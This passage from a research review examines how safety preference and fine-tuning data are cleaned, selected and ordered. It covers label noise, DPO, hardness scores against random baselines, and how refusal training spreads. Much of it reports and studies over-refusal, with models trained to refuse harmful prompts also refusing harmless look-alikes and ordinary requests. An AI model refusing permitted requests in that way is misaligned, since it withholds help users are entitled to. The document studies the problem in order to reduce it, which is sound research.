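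Only about 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF favour an unsafe reply over a safe one, according to figures from Kumar and colleagues, who nonetheless describe its safety labels as "effectively inverted". In most of the other pairs, both replies are unsafe, and the label may well be correct about which is less harmful. HH-RLHF has the opposite problem, because both replies are safe in most of its pairs.

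A preference pair can teach a model the wrong behavior even when both replies are safe. In an example from HH-RLHF, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen reply is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected reply declines. Neither reveals the address, so a judge that reads them separately could pass both, but DPO would still make the refusal less likely.

The judge's strictness probably explains little of the 82% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 200 model answers, half of which it had called unsafe. It agreed with people on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it called an answer safe that people considered unsafe. If it was equally lenient with the datasets, the true share of unsafe chosen replies in PKU-SafeRLHF is slightly higher than reported. The share of safe rejected replies in HH-RLHF would fall from 87%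 to about 76%, and about 1,400 of the chosen replies in PiKacHHU would be unsafe. These are rough estimates, because the 200 answers responded to openly harmful prompts and came from neither dataset. Guan and colleagues also found that only 8.6% of the pairs in their larger copy of PKU-SafeRLHF were contrastive.

Whether an example is wrong also depends on how harm is defined. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to hide a license plate to get free gas, and the chosen reply includes a muddled remark about hiding the plate in the trunk. Kumar and colleagues consider this active assistance. A judge that counted only usable information as harmful, like the one Guan and colleagues used, might well have passed it.

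Helpfulness data explain much more of the HH-RLHF figures. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check the parts of HH-RLHF separately. It flagged 903 of 2,307 test pairs (39%) from the red-teaming part as toxic, but only 18 of 2,341 from the main helpfulness part. About 73% of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected concern helpfulness. If the single-turn subset has the same mix and 99% of the replies in its helpfulness pairs are safe, then about 56% of rejected replies in its red-teaming part are safe and about 22% of chosen replies are unsafe. Those are still serious faults for DPO, but they are much smaller than the 87% figure suggests, because most of the discarded pairs were never meant to teach safety.

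Liu, Yi and colleagues produced the cleaned training set CHH-RLHF by removing only 4.7% of 76,256 training pairs, because the chosen reply was toxic, the replies were empty or identical, or the difference was too small for GPT-4 to judge consistently. They kept another 27% on which GPT-4 disagreed with the original label. DPO on the cleaned data raised LLaMA-7B's harmlessness score from −9.7 to −8.9 and Pythia-2.8B's from −10.3 to −9.5, as measured by a separate reward model. GPT-4 had flagged fewer than 1% of the training pairs as toxic, a rate similar to that in the helpfulness part, so the set probably contained little red-teaming data. The result is therefore better evidence for correcting labels in general than for filtering a safety set.

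A reward model may also learn from pairs that are unsuitable for DPO. In an indirect test of this, *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF with its original human labels scored 92.4% on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether such models prefer the better of two replies. A reward model only has to learn which reply is less harmful. It can then score a refusal above both replies in the training pair, whereas DPO directly raises the probability of the chosen reply.

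Kumar and colleagues did not train a model on the uncleaned pairs, so their audit does not measure the benefit of cleaning. Their results with a second dataset suggest that contrastive labels are not enough if they are unreliable. They built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the Peking University group, by matching safe-labelled and unsafe-labelled replies to the same prompt. Llama-3-8B with its built-in refusals removed still gave harmful answers to 72% of harmful test prompts after ordinary DPO on 36,293 of these pairs, compared with 22% after DPO on about 7,400 pairs from PiKacHHU.

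The models also ranked only about 63% of held-out BeaverTails pairs correctly, compared with about 89% for PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as a sign of noise. The BeaverTails pairs cover only 4,617 prompts, with about ten pairs for each, so a lack of variety may have contributed.

### Why the best cut ranges from a fifth to nine tenths

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, September 2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, seems to favour removing much less data. It compares 13 methods on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. In the main experiment, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on the chosen replies and then with DPO on the pairs. They varied the share of data removed for two methods. One trains eight reward models on the dataset and removes the pairs in which the chosen reply has the smallest lead over the rejected one. The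 other compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each reply.

Yeh and Li removed 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the pairs and concluded that removing between 20 and 30% worked best. That range is close to earlier estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF, as the label-noise formula would suggest.

Their detailed results are much less regular. Across two methods, four datasets and two measures of success, a cut of 20 or 30% was best in eight of 16 comparisons. Chance alone would produce that result, since those are two of the four options. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method based on predicting replies did best on both measures with a 10% cut, while the reward-gap method had its highest average reward at 20% and its best head-to-head result at 40%. The evidence therefore supports some cleaning, but not a general rule that removing more than 30% does harm.

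The head-to-head measure also favors cleaning. GPT-4o compared answers from the model trained on cleaned data with answers from the model trained on the original data, and Yeh and Li counted ties together with wins, so the rate can exceed 50% without any improvement. On UltraFeedback, for instance, cutting 20% of the data by reward gap gave a win-or-tie rate of 68%, while the average reward fell from 4.109 to 3.889.

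A method that cut far more data did well in the same benchmark. It kept only the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model rated most complex, and it raised the average reward from 6.318 to 7.034 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 6.001 to 6.720 on HH-RLHF. If it selected from all of HH-RLHF, it removed more than 95% of that data. So the best share to remove depends on how the filter ranks pairs, even with the same model and measure.

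The studies also disagree about which pairs are bad and what the training is for:

| Study | Pairs removed | Share removed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and Li | Those whose ranking looks doubtful | 10–40% | General quality of answers |
| Guan and colleagues | Those without one safe and one unsafe reply | 91% | Attack success |
| Kumar and colleagues | Those without a safe chosen and an unsafe rejected reply | 88% | No comparison with uncleaned data |
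| Razin and colleagues | Those whose replies are too similar | 85–95% | Refusals |

A pair of unsafe replies can be ranked correctly. A filter that removes wrong labels would keep such a pair, while one that keeps only contrastive pairs would drop it. By Kumar and colleagues' figures, whether four in five pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF are kept depends on which of these filters is used. Pairs of safe replies may teach a model to write clearer and more useful answers, which would raise its average reward but do nothing against an attack. Light filtering suits someone training a general assistant on mixed preferences, and heavy filtering suits someone using DPO to teach refusal. The range that Yeh and Li tested could not have revealed an optimum near 90%.

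Swapping the labels of doubtful pairs usually worked less well than removing them. In the Skywork reward-model experiment, swapping made many discarded pairs useful again. But when Yeh and Li used a majority vote of six reward models to find doubtful pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, removing them raised the average reward from 6.318 to 8.478, while swapping their labels lowered it to 3.179. They point out that swapping can't repair a pair in which both replies are harmful. When a single language-model judge has to choose between two harmful replies, it agrees with the existing label about half the time, and those pairs stay in the set. Six models are more likely to split their votes, which gives the filter a better chance of catching such pairs.

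The exact size of these effects is doubtful. Removing only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that all six reward models voted against halved the average reward, to 3.273, although these should have been the most clearly mislabelled pairs. Removing a larger group that included them raised the reward. This discrepancy is hard to explain, though variation between training runs may be part of the reason.

Some developers treat each kind of pair differently. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta left out pairs in which the chosen reply was unsafe and the other was safe. This kind of pair was the rarest in Kumar and colleagues' audit. SafeDPO, a recent variant of DPO that uses a safety label for each reply, swaps the chosen and rejected labels in those pairs, according to *BSO* (2026), and discards pairs with two unsafe replies, according to *Suan* (2026). It has no comparable rule for pairs with two safe replies,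 although training on pairs of refusals weakened Razin and colleagues' models.

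## Whether scoring examples beats picking them at random

After removing the wrong and irrelevant examples, a developer may still have more left than they want to train on. They can score the rest, for example by how often the model fails on each prompt, and keep the highest-scoring ones. They can also pick the same number at random, which takes no extra work. In the few safety experiments that compare the two, scoring usually does better. But the advantage shrinks after the first few hundred examples in one study and comes with more over-refusal in another.

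### What a random baseline adds

If a model trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples is as safe as one trained on all 40,000, scoring may have selected the examples that matter, or any 1,000 might have done as well because safety sets contain many near-repeats. Comparing with the full set can't show which explanation is right, so a test also needs a random baseline, meaning a model trained in the same way on a randomly drawn subset of the same size, so that only the choice of examples differs. The tests of Cliff-as-a-Judge and STAR-1 had no such baseline.

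Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) compared selected examples with random ones in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*. They mixed small numbers of safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data, and their abstract reports up to 41% less harm. That figure matches a run with 100 selected examples, which lowered the average harm score from 2.37 to 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 4. But 100 random examples from the same pool lowered it to 1.84, so more than half of the improvement required no selection.

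One random draw isn't enough for a comparison either, because scores vary from draw to draw. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on five random sets of 10,000 general instructions in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, and its average test score ranged from 51.6 to 54.0. A selection method that scored 53.5 would have beaten three of those draws and lost to two.

Without a random baseline, even a careful test of a filter is hard to interpret. An early example is *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, in which one language model wrote attacks on another, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, over several rounds. The researchers fine-tuned the target only on those of its own answers that scored above a safety threshold on one reward model and a helpfulness threshold on another. They tried safety thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and helpfulness thresholds from 0 to 0.6.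 Thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best, though results changed little across the range. A stricter threshold leaves better answers but fewer of them, so the sweep can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The safety reward model was also used to judge the outcome. By its scores, the share of violating answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, while human annotators found a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

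### The hardest half against a random half

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran a more direct test in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They used two models that Meta had already safety-trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and drew 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. Each model answered every request 64 times. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers labeled it harmful. The share of harmful answers is the request's hardness score.

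The 8B model never answered 2,607 of the requests harmfully and always answered five harmfully. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 2,388 requests. For the 3B model, they dropped 2,504 requests that never got a harmful answer and eight that always did, which left 2,488. For each remaining request, they randomly picked one of the model's own safe answers as the training reply. They then fine-tuned each model on the hardest half of its remaining requests and, separately, on a random half. A request in both halves had the same reply in each.

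They also repeated both runs with a benign look-alike after every harmful request. The table gives the attack success rate on new disguised requests from WildJailbreak and the share of WildJailbreak's benign look-alikes that each model refused, in per cent:

| Training data | ASR, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B | ASR, 3B | Over-refusal, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
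| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Hardest half, with look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| Random half, with look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

Without the look-alikes, it hardly mattered which half the models were trained on. Either half brought the attack success rate close to zero, partly because the models had learned to refuse nearly everything that resembled a jailbreak.

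With the look-alikes, the hardest half lowered the attack success rate on both models by about three points more than the random half. It also raised over-refusal by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier requests in the random half may teach a model to make finer distinctions.

A developer could also make the random half safer by mixing in fewer look-alikes, but the model would then refuse more often. The two random runs mark the ends of that range. If the mixtures in between fall on a straight line, the 8B model trained on random examples would have to refuse about 58% of look-alikes to match the hard mixture's attack success rate of 5.1%. The model trained on the hard mixture refused 49%. For the 3B model, the corresponding figures are about 75% and 66%. This rough estimate suggests that scoring did more than make the models refuse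 more often. But Gupta and colleagues list only one random seed, so some of the gap may be luck.

The design probably understates how much a hardness score can help. A random half shares about half its requests with the hardest half, and for the 8B model the cutoff between the halves was a score of only 9%, so the model handled many of the "hard" requests safely nine times in ten. The hard run also trained from the hardest request to the easiest, while the random run trained in random order.

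The original 8B model had an attack success rate of 3.2% on a second set of disguised requests, taken from WildGuardMix. The hard mixture lowered it to 2.9%, but the random mixture raised it to 4.4%. Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed models stayed well below the original on all three of their safety tests, but that is not true of the WildGuardMix test.

The experiment also doesn't test the option that needs the least computation, a random sample of all 5,000 requests. More than half of such a sample would be requests that the 8B model never failed. Both halves came from a pool from which those requests had already been removed, so the results don't show what effect removing them had. The filtering took 320,000 answers and 960,000 classifier verdicts per model to choose about 1,200 training requests.

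### Prompts that give no gradient

Gupta and colleagues left out the requests that a model never failed because they saw nothing in them to learn from. In one kind of reinforcement learning, this is exactly true. In group-relative methods, of which DeepSeek's GRPO is the best known, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt and each answer earns a reward r. Training compares an answer only with the others in its group:

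advantage of answer i = (r_i − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

The update then adds up, over the group, each answer's advantage times ∇log π(answer), the same kind of gradient that DPO uses.

Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0. If all eight answers to a prompt are safe, the average is 1, so every advantage is zero and the prompt's rewards don't affect the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so developers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Eight harmful answers also give zero advantages, because they all earn the same reward. A penalty for drifting from the reference model can still change the weights, but it doesn't depend on the rewards.

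If the model answers a prompt harmfully with probability p, a group of eight answers includes both harmful and harmless ones with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% when p is one half, 55% at the 9% cut-off in the hardness experiment, and 12% for a prompt that the model answers harmfully once in 64 attempts. A developer who trains on many prompts of the last kind would waste most of the computation.

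Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own safe answers has a similar property. Averaged over all the safe answers the model might have written, the change in its weights follows ∇log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a harmful answer. This is the direction that raises the probability of a safe answer fastest. In the simplest case, where a single parameter z sets p = σ(z), the average push on z is proportional to p. A request that the model answers harmfully 80% of the time therefore gives about 50 times as strong a push as one it answers harmfully once in 64, and a request it never answers harmfully gives none. A single example still pulls the model towards the wording of one answer, but these pulls cancel out on average.

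The two methods get their strongest push from different prompts. In group-relative training, the average push before dividing by the standard deviation is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is greatest when the model fails half the time and small when it nearly always fails. In supervised training on safe answers, the push is strongest on prompts where the model nearly always fails, as long as it produces at least one safe answer to copy. A ranking of prompts made for one method may therefore not suit the other.

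Despite these calculations, a prompt the model has never failed can still be useful. A prompt with a true failure rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing 64 safe answers in a row, yet an attacker who tried it 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The model may also start to fail on such a prompt as training changes it. And if a person or a stronger model wrote the reply, the pulls no longer cancel, so the example can still teach a better way to refuse.

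### Refusals from every category

Pham and colleagues selected examples by type instead of hardness. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a collection that Bianchi and colleagues built. Although the collection is meant for safety training, it also contains harmless requests and replies that don't refuse. A classifier sorted the examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the reply refused it, and a language model assigned each example to categories of harm.

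In a trial with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The researchers then compared random draws with three kinds of selection. One took equal numbers from each category of harm, and another did the same using only refusals of harmful requests. A third took the examples closest to the average of their category, which are the most typical ones. The attack success rates on SALAD-Bench, a large collection of harmful prompts, were, in per cent:

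| Examples added | Random | Equal categories | Equal categories, refusals only | Most typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 28.6 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 | 23.9 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| 350 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

Selecting refusals from every category beat random selection at every size. The lead was 7 percentage points with 150 examples and less than 1 point with 1,000. By interpolation between the rows, 150 selected examples did as well as about 200 random ones, and 500 selected examples did as well as about 790. Selection is useful if someone has to write each example by hand, but a developer who already has the whole collection can get the same benefit by adding more examples at random.

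Most of the gain with 150 examples came from balancing the categories, which lowered the rate by 4 points. Restricting the choice to refusals lowered it by another 3 points. Both are coarse rules about an example's content, closer to a relevance filter than to a ranking of individual examples.

The typical examples did better than random ones at sizes up to 150 examples and worse from 250 onwards. Sorscher and colleagues similarly found that easy examples work best when data are scarce. But the typical examples were tested in only one run at each size, while Pham and colleagues repeated the random draws ten times, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that either method is better.

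*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), another version of the same study, adds four models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. With 50 and 100 examples, refusals from every category gave a lower harm score than random examples in all eight comparisons, though in one the difference was small (0.70 versus 0.72).

In a further experiment, the researchers took unsafe answers to harmful prompts in BeaverTails and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as refusals. These examples lowered the attack success rate more than random safe-labelled pairs from BeaverTails did. Rewriting about 3,000 examples cost roughly 70 cents, so repairing examples can be cheap enough to compete with selecting them. However, the two sets differed in both prompts and replies, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

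### Ordering pairs by difficulty

A developer can also use a difficulty score to decide when the model sees each example. Kumar and colleagues did this in Staged-Competence, a version of DPO that moves from easy pairs to hard ones. They rank the pairs by the preference alignment margin described earlier, split them into three equal buckets, and train the model on the easiest bucket first. At the start of each later stage, the current model replaces the reference model, so further change is measured from that point.

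Each stage starts with only the easier pairs in the bucket. After a fraction t of the stage, training samples from roughly the easiest √t of the bucket, so about half the pairs are available a quarter of the way through.

Kumar and colleagues trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, with three seeds each, and tested them on harmful prompts from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. The average share of harmful answers was 23.5% with ordinary DPO and 9.9% with Staged-Competence.

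They describe the method as data-efficient because it matched ordinary DPO with 75% of the pairs. Averages over the same three tests, in per cent, show more than that:

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| Staged-Competence, 50% | 12.3 | 46.0 |
| Staged-Competence, 75% | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4 | 4.0 |

With 75% of the pairs, the method easily beat ordinary DPO on both models. But dropping a quarter of the data raised Qwen's share of harmful answers from 4.0% to 16.1%, which supports keeping the volume, while LLaMA did no worse with the smaller set. Each figure comes from one training run, and ordinary DPO on Qwen varied by about ten points between seeds on one of the tests. Training on the smaller sets also meant fewer weight updates.

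This experiment provides little evidence about selection by score, because Kumar and colleagues removed pairs at random from each bucket to preserve the mix of difficulty. They also didn't run ordinary DPO on 75% of the pairs. The full-data comparison shows that their training procedure helped, but not that it gets better results from a smaller set than ordinary DPO would.

The procedure gives hard pairs less weight, which may be part of why it works. A pair at rank d in its bucket, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, becomes available only after a fraction d² of the stage. If training samples evenly from the available pairs, the expected number of draws for that pair is 2(1 − d) times the average. The easiest pair gets twice the average, one at rank 0.9 gets a fifth of it, and the hardest gets almost no draws.

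The same study tested two simpler methods. Training on the pairs in a fixed order from easy to hard in each pass, with every pair used equally often, gave 19.3% harmful answers. Gradually expanding the pool of available pairs to the whole set, so that the hardest pairs were drawn least often, gave 13.9%. It may therefore help to repeat hard pairs less often. Some are rated hard because their label is doubtful or because, as in the example of the neighbour's loans, a proper refusal gets the wrong score. But the gradual change in difficulty could also explain the improvement. A run that kept the gradual schedule but drew every pair equally often, or kept the new frequencies but drew pairs in random order, would separate the two explanations.

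### When random selection wins

Researchers have compared scores with random selection far more often for general instruction tuning, where the aim is a capable assistant. Most scores have performed poorly. Xia and colleagues tested six methods in which a model or simple algorithm scores the data without help from a stronger model. They selected 10,000 examples from each of two large collections, trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them, and compared the results with those from five random draws.

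No method was significantly better than random selection. But the significance test was weak because it pooled scores from very different tasks, and the variation between tasks would have hidden a gain of a point or two.

The average scores are more informative. Of the 24 combinations of method, model and collection, five scored above the best random draw and ten scored below the worst. If the methods were no different from random selection, about four combinations would be expected in each group, so five is close to chance, while ten is more than twice the expected number.

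Xia and colleagues traced some of the failures to length. One score compares how well a model predicts a reply with and without its instruction. In one collection, the instructions selected by this score averaged only 42 tokens (word fragments). Another score tended to select long replies to simple instructions. Grouping similar examples and taking the best from each group usually helped, so the researchers concluded that variety matters more than quality at this scale. Random selection already preserves a collection's variety.

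Diddee and Ippolito (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Chasing Random*, using more than 60 set-ups with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two answers, only one of the four methods, DEITA, consistently beat random selection. DEITA combines a quality score with a check that each new example differs from those already chosen. The ranking of methods also changed with the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, random selection did worst.

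Most individual scoring methods couldn't reliably beat a random draw, which could include some of the same examples, but the examples selected by all the methods were useful as a group. When Diddee and Ippolito drew random sets only from examples that no method had selected, models trained on those sets usually did worse than the others.

Scoring could also cost more than it saved. For a collection of 52,000 examples, two of the methods cost about $111 and $34 to run, while training on the whole collection cost about $16.

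### A similarity score that beat random selection

The best result for selection comes from *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, RDS+, needs a few dozen to a few hundred sample queries that show what the developer wants the model to do well. It runs each query and each candidate example through the model and averages the last layer's hidden states, giving later tokens more weight. It then cycles through the queries, adding the most similar remaining example for each.

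They selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million, trained Llama 2 7B on them and averaged its scores on seven tests:

| What the method keeps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Examples most similar to the queries (RDS+) | 50.9 |
| Random, with equal numbers from each source | 47.5 |
| Random | 44.5 |
| Examples of middling difficulty for the model to predict | 41.3 |
| Examples hardest for the model to predict | 36.6 |

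Training on all 5.8 million examples gave a score of 50.8, so RDS+ did no worse with about 6% of the pool. A similar method that used a separate embedding model scored 48.0, slightly above the better random baseline. The other methods did worse than that baseline.

The bottom row shows the risk of taking the hardest examples. Text that a model predicts poorly may be unusual and instructive, but it may also be garbled, mislabelled or in a strange format, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases. For safety data, scoring requests by whether the model's answers are harmful avoids much of this problem because it measures the behaviour that the developer wants to change. This score still depends on the classifiers, and a request can look hard because they keep labelling harmless answers to it as harmful.

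The size of safety datasets limits how far this result applies to them. Ivison and colleagues estimate that RDS+ saves more computation than it uses only when it selects at least about 326,000 examples. Open safety sets are usually much smaller, so a developer who only wants to save computing time would do better to pick examples at random or use them all. Scoring is easier to justify when someone must write or check each example, or when every extra refusal in the training set makes the model less useful.

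RDS+ also used information that random selection didn't, because its queries came from examples in the same style as the tests. Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of this by taking the queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, instead. The average barely fell, from 50.9 to 50.4. But when they repeated the comparison with a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena Hard queries gave 67.3, well below the 74.7 from balanced random selection. Queries in the style of the tests gave 76.1.

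Ivison and colleagues did not measure safety. For a safety set, the natural queries would be attacks the developer already knows about. RDS+ could then find more examples like them. But if real attackers use different attacks, the Llama 3.1 result suggests that the selected set could do worse than a random one.

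## How filtering changes refusals of harmless requests

Recent experiments suggest that needless refusals depend less on the number of safety examples than on whether the set includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and on how its refusals are worded. Filtering can easily change both. Each side in the dispute over safety data claims that its policy leads to fewer needless refusals. Supporters of small sets cite the exaggerated refusals that Bianchi and colleagues saw after training on 2,000 safety examples, while supporters of volume answer that a large set such as WildJailbreak has room for the harmless look-alikes.

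### How refusals spread

Training a model to refuse one prompt also changes how it responds to others. If a small training step makes a refusal y more likely after a harmful prompt x, the effect on another prompt x′ is approximately

change in log π(y | x′) ≈ η · ⟨∇log π(y | x′), ∇log π(y | x)⟩

Here η is the step size, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The model therefore becomes more likely to refuse any prompt whose gradient resembles the harmful prompt's, regardless of the user's intent.

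Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked a closely related measure of similarity during safety training. The similarity between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was high and stayed about the same throughout, so further training on refusals kept raising the refusal rate for both. For example, one harmful prompt was about "terminating people I don't like", and one look-alike was about how to eliminate jobs at a company. They trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest resisted 75%, but refusals of look-alikes passed 20%. For a time, the smallest model also had about a 10% chance of refusing ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

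The same reasoning explains why harmless look-alikes help. Training a model to answer one makes it less likely to refuse similar prompts, which offsets some of the spread of refusals. Some of those similar prompts are harmful, so the correction can also make the model somewhat less safe, as it did when Wang and colleagues added harmless requests to STAR-1. A relevance filter that keeps only harmful prompts removes the correction, and over-refusal rose steeply when the WildJailbreak researchers left out all their harmless examples.

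López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found that refusals can spread well beyond the subject of the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as targeted propaganda, using only harmful political prompts paired with refusals. The model's refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its rate of unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%.

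### Look-alikes made from the harmful prompts

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. Someone who asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office also mentions cabinets, documents and offices, and asks for a list of steps. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless cues refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else, so that the filing-cabinet request became one about retrieving the documents legally.

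They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost its built-in refusals, giving refusals a fifth of the weight in the loss and harmless data the rest. Training raised the model's refusal rate on the rewritten requests from 4% to 71%. When GPT-4o reworded these requests more freely and dropped details such as the cabinet, the rate was 45%. When trained without any harmless data, the model refused at least 96% of the requests in every version.

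Some of that fall could be because vaguer requests sound less suspicious. Before training, Llama 2 already refused 22% of the closest rewrites and 3% of the loosest, a gap of 19 points. After a variant of the same training, it refused 67% and 32%, a gap of 35 points. Similarity to the training prompts therefore seems to have its own effect on refusals.

Xue and colleagues next used the rewritten requests as training data, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. The table averages refusals over five sets of harmless prompts and attack success over three sets of harmful ones, in per cent:

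| Model and training method | Harmless data | Harmless prompts refused | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | | 6.5 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3, SFT | Alpaca | 89.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, SFT | Rewritten requests | 28.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | | 3.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | Alpaca | 67.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | Rewritten requests | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 34.9 | 2.8 |
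| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Rewritten requests | 16.2 | 13.3 |

Training on the rewritten requests lowered over-refusal in every comparison, using about one ninetieth of the data. It also let more attacks through, with an increase of more than ten percentage points under reinforcement learning.

The size of the benefit is doubtful because the Alpaca runs did so badly. After SFT with Alpaca, Llama 3 refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues used a similar amount of Alpaca data and saw nothing this severe, so the way Xue and colleagues weighted or mixed the two kinds of data may have made general instructions look worse than they usually are. Another reason for doubt is that Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

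Another of their experiments built the harmless training data from looser rewordings of the harmful prompts instead of close ones. Refusals on Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, rose from 21% with the close rewordings to 55% and then 60% as the rewordings became looser. The 60% is slightly worse than the 57% with Alpaca. Attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%. Harmless data thus reduced refusals mainly when it shared the wording of the harmful prompts, so a filter that discards near-duplicates across the two groups could remove the most useful examples.

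Lu and colleagues propose a different remedy. Before safety training, they train the model's middle layers to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes less similarly, so that the model later refuses fewer of the look-alikes. This method still requires look-alikes (they used 250, along with 500 harmful prompts), so a developer who has filtered them out would have to collect them again.

### Refusal statements and rationales

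A typical refusal has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. To separate the two, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection and had a language model rewrite each reply in three forms: the statement alone, the rationale alone, and the statement followed by the rationale. They mixed these with 1,024 general instructions and trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

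They repeated the training with 256 to 2,048 safety examples, which makes this one of the few tests of how volume affects over-refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered properly was, in per cent:

| Safety examples | Statement only | Rationale only | Statement and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 71 | 39 |
| 512 | 32 | 75 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 71 | 36 |
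| 2,048 | 16 | 70 | 35 |

In all twelve runs, the model complied with at most 6% of the prompts in each of two sets of plain harmful requests. Adding examples made over-refusal much worse when the replies were bare statements but made almost no difference when the replies were rationales. This weakens the argument that volume itself causes over-refusal.

The other three models followed this pattern less closely. Between 256 and 2,048 rationale-only examples, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 75% to 68% for Mistral, from 68% to 60% for Gemma and from 65% to 54% for Qwen. Qwen's 11-point drop was the same as with bare statements. At every size, all the models answered far more harmless prompts with rationales than with bare statements, but adding more examples still sometimes increased refusals. If the number of general instructions stayed at 1,024, the safety examples also grew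 from a fifth of the training mixture to two thirds, so their larger share may explain the losses as well as their larger number does.

Kim and Kim ran several checks on the cause, all with 256 examples. Rationales are longer than refusal statements, so they cut each rationale to its first sentence. Llama still answered 74% of the harmless prompts, which rules out length as the main reason. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale lowered the share it answered from 71% to 44%, though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Rotating among 15 differently worded refusal statements raised the share to 55%, from 39% with the usual wording. The model seems to learn easily to link a fixed opening with alarming words.

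Kim and Kim also tested that attachment directly by adding the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training replies whose prompts contained a chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal", and leaving the other replies as rationales. They tried five words on four models, and in all 20 cases the model answered fewer harmless prompts containing the chosen word than it did after rationale-only training. Llama, for example, answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%. With 50 test prompts per word, the smaller drops could be due to chance, and three of the four models answered fewer prompts about money whichever word was chosen. Still, a drop in all 20 cases is good evidence that models learn to refuse in response to single words.

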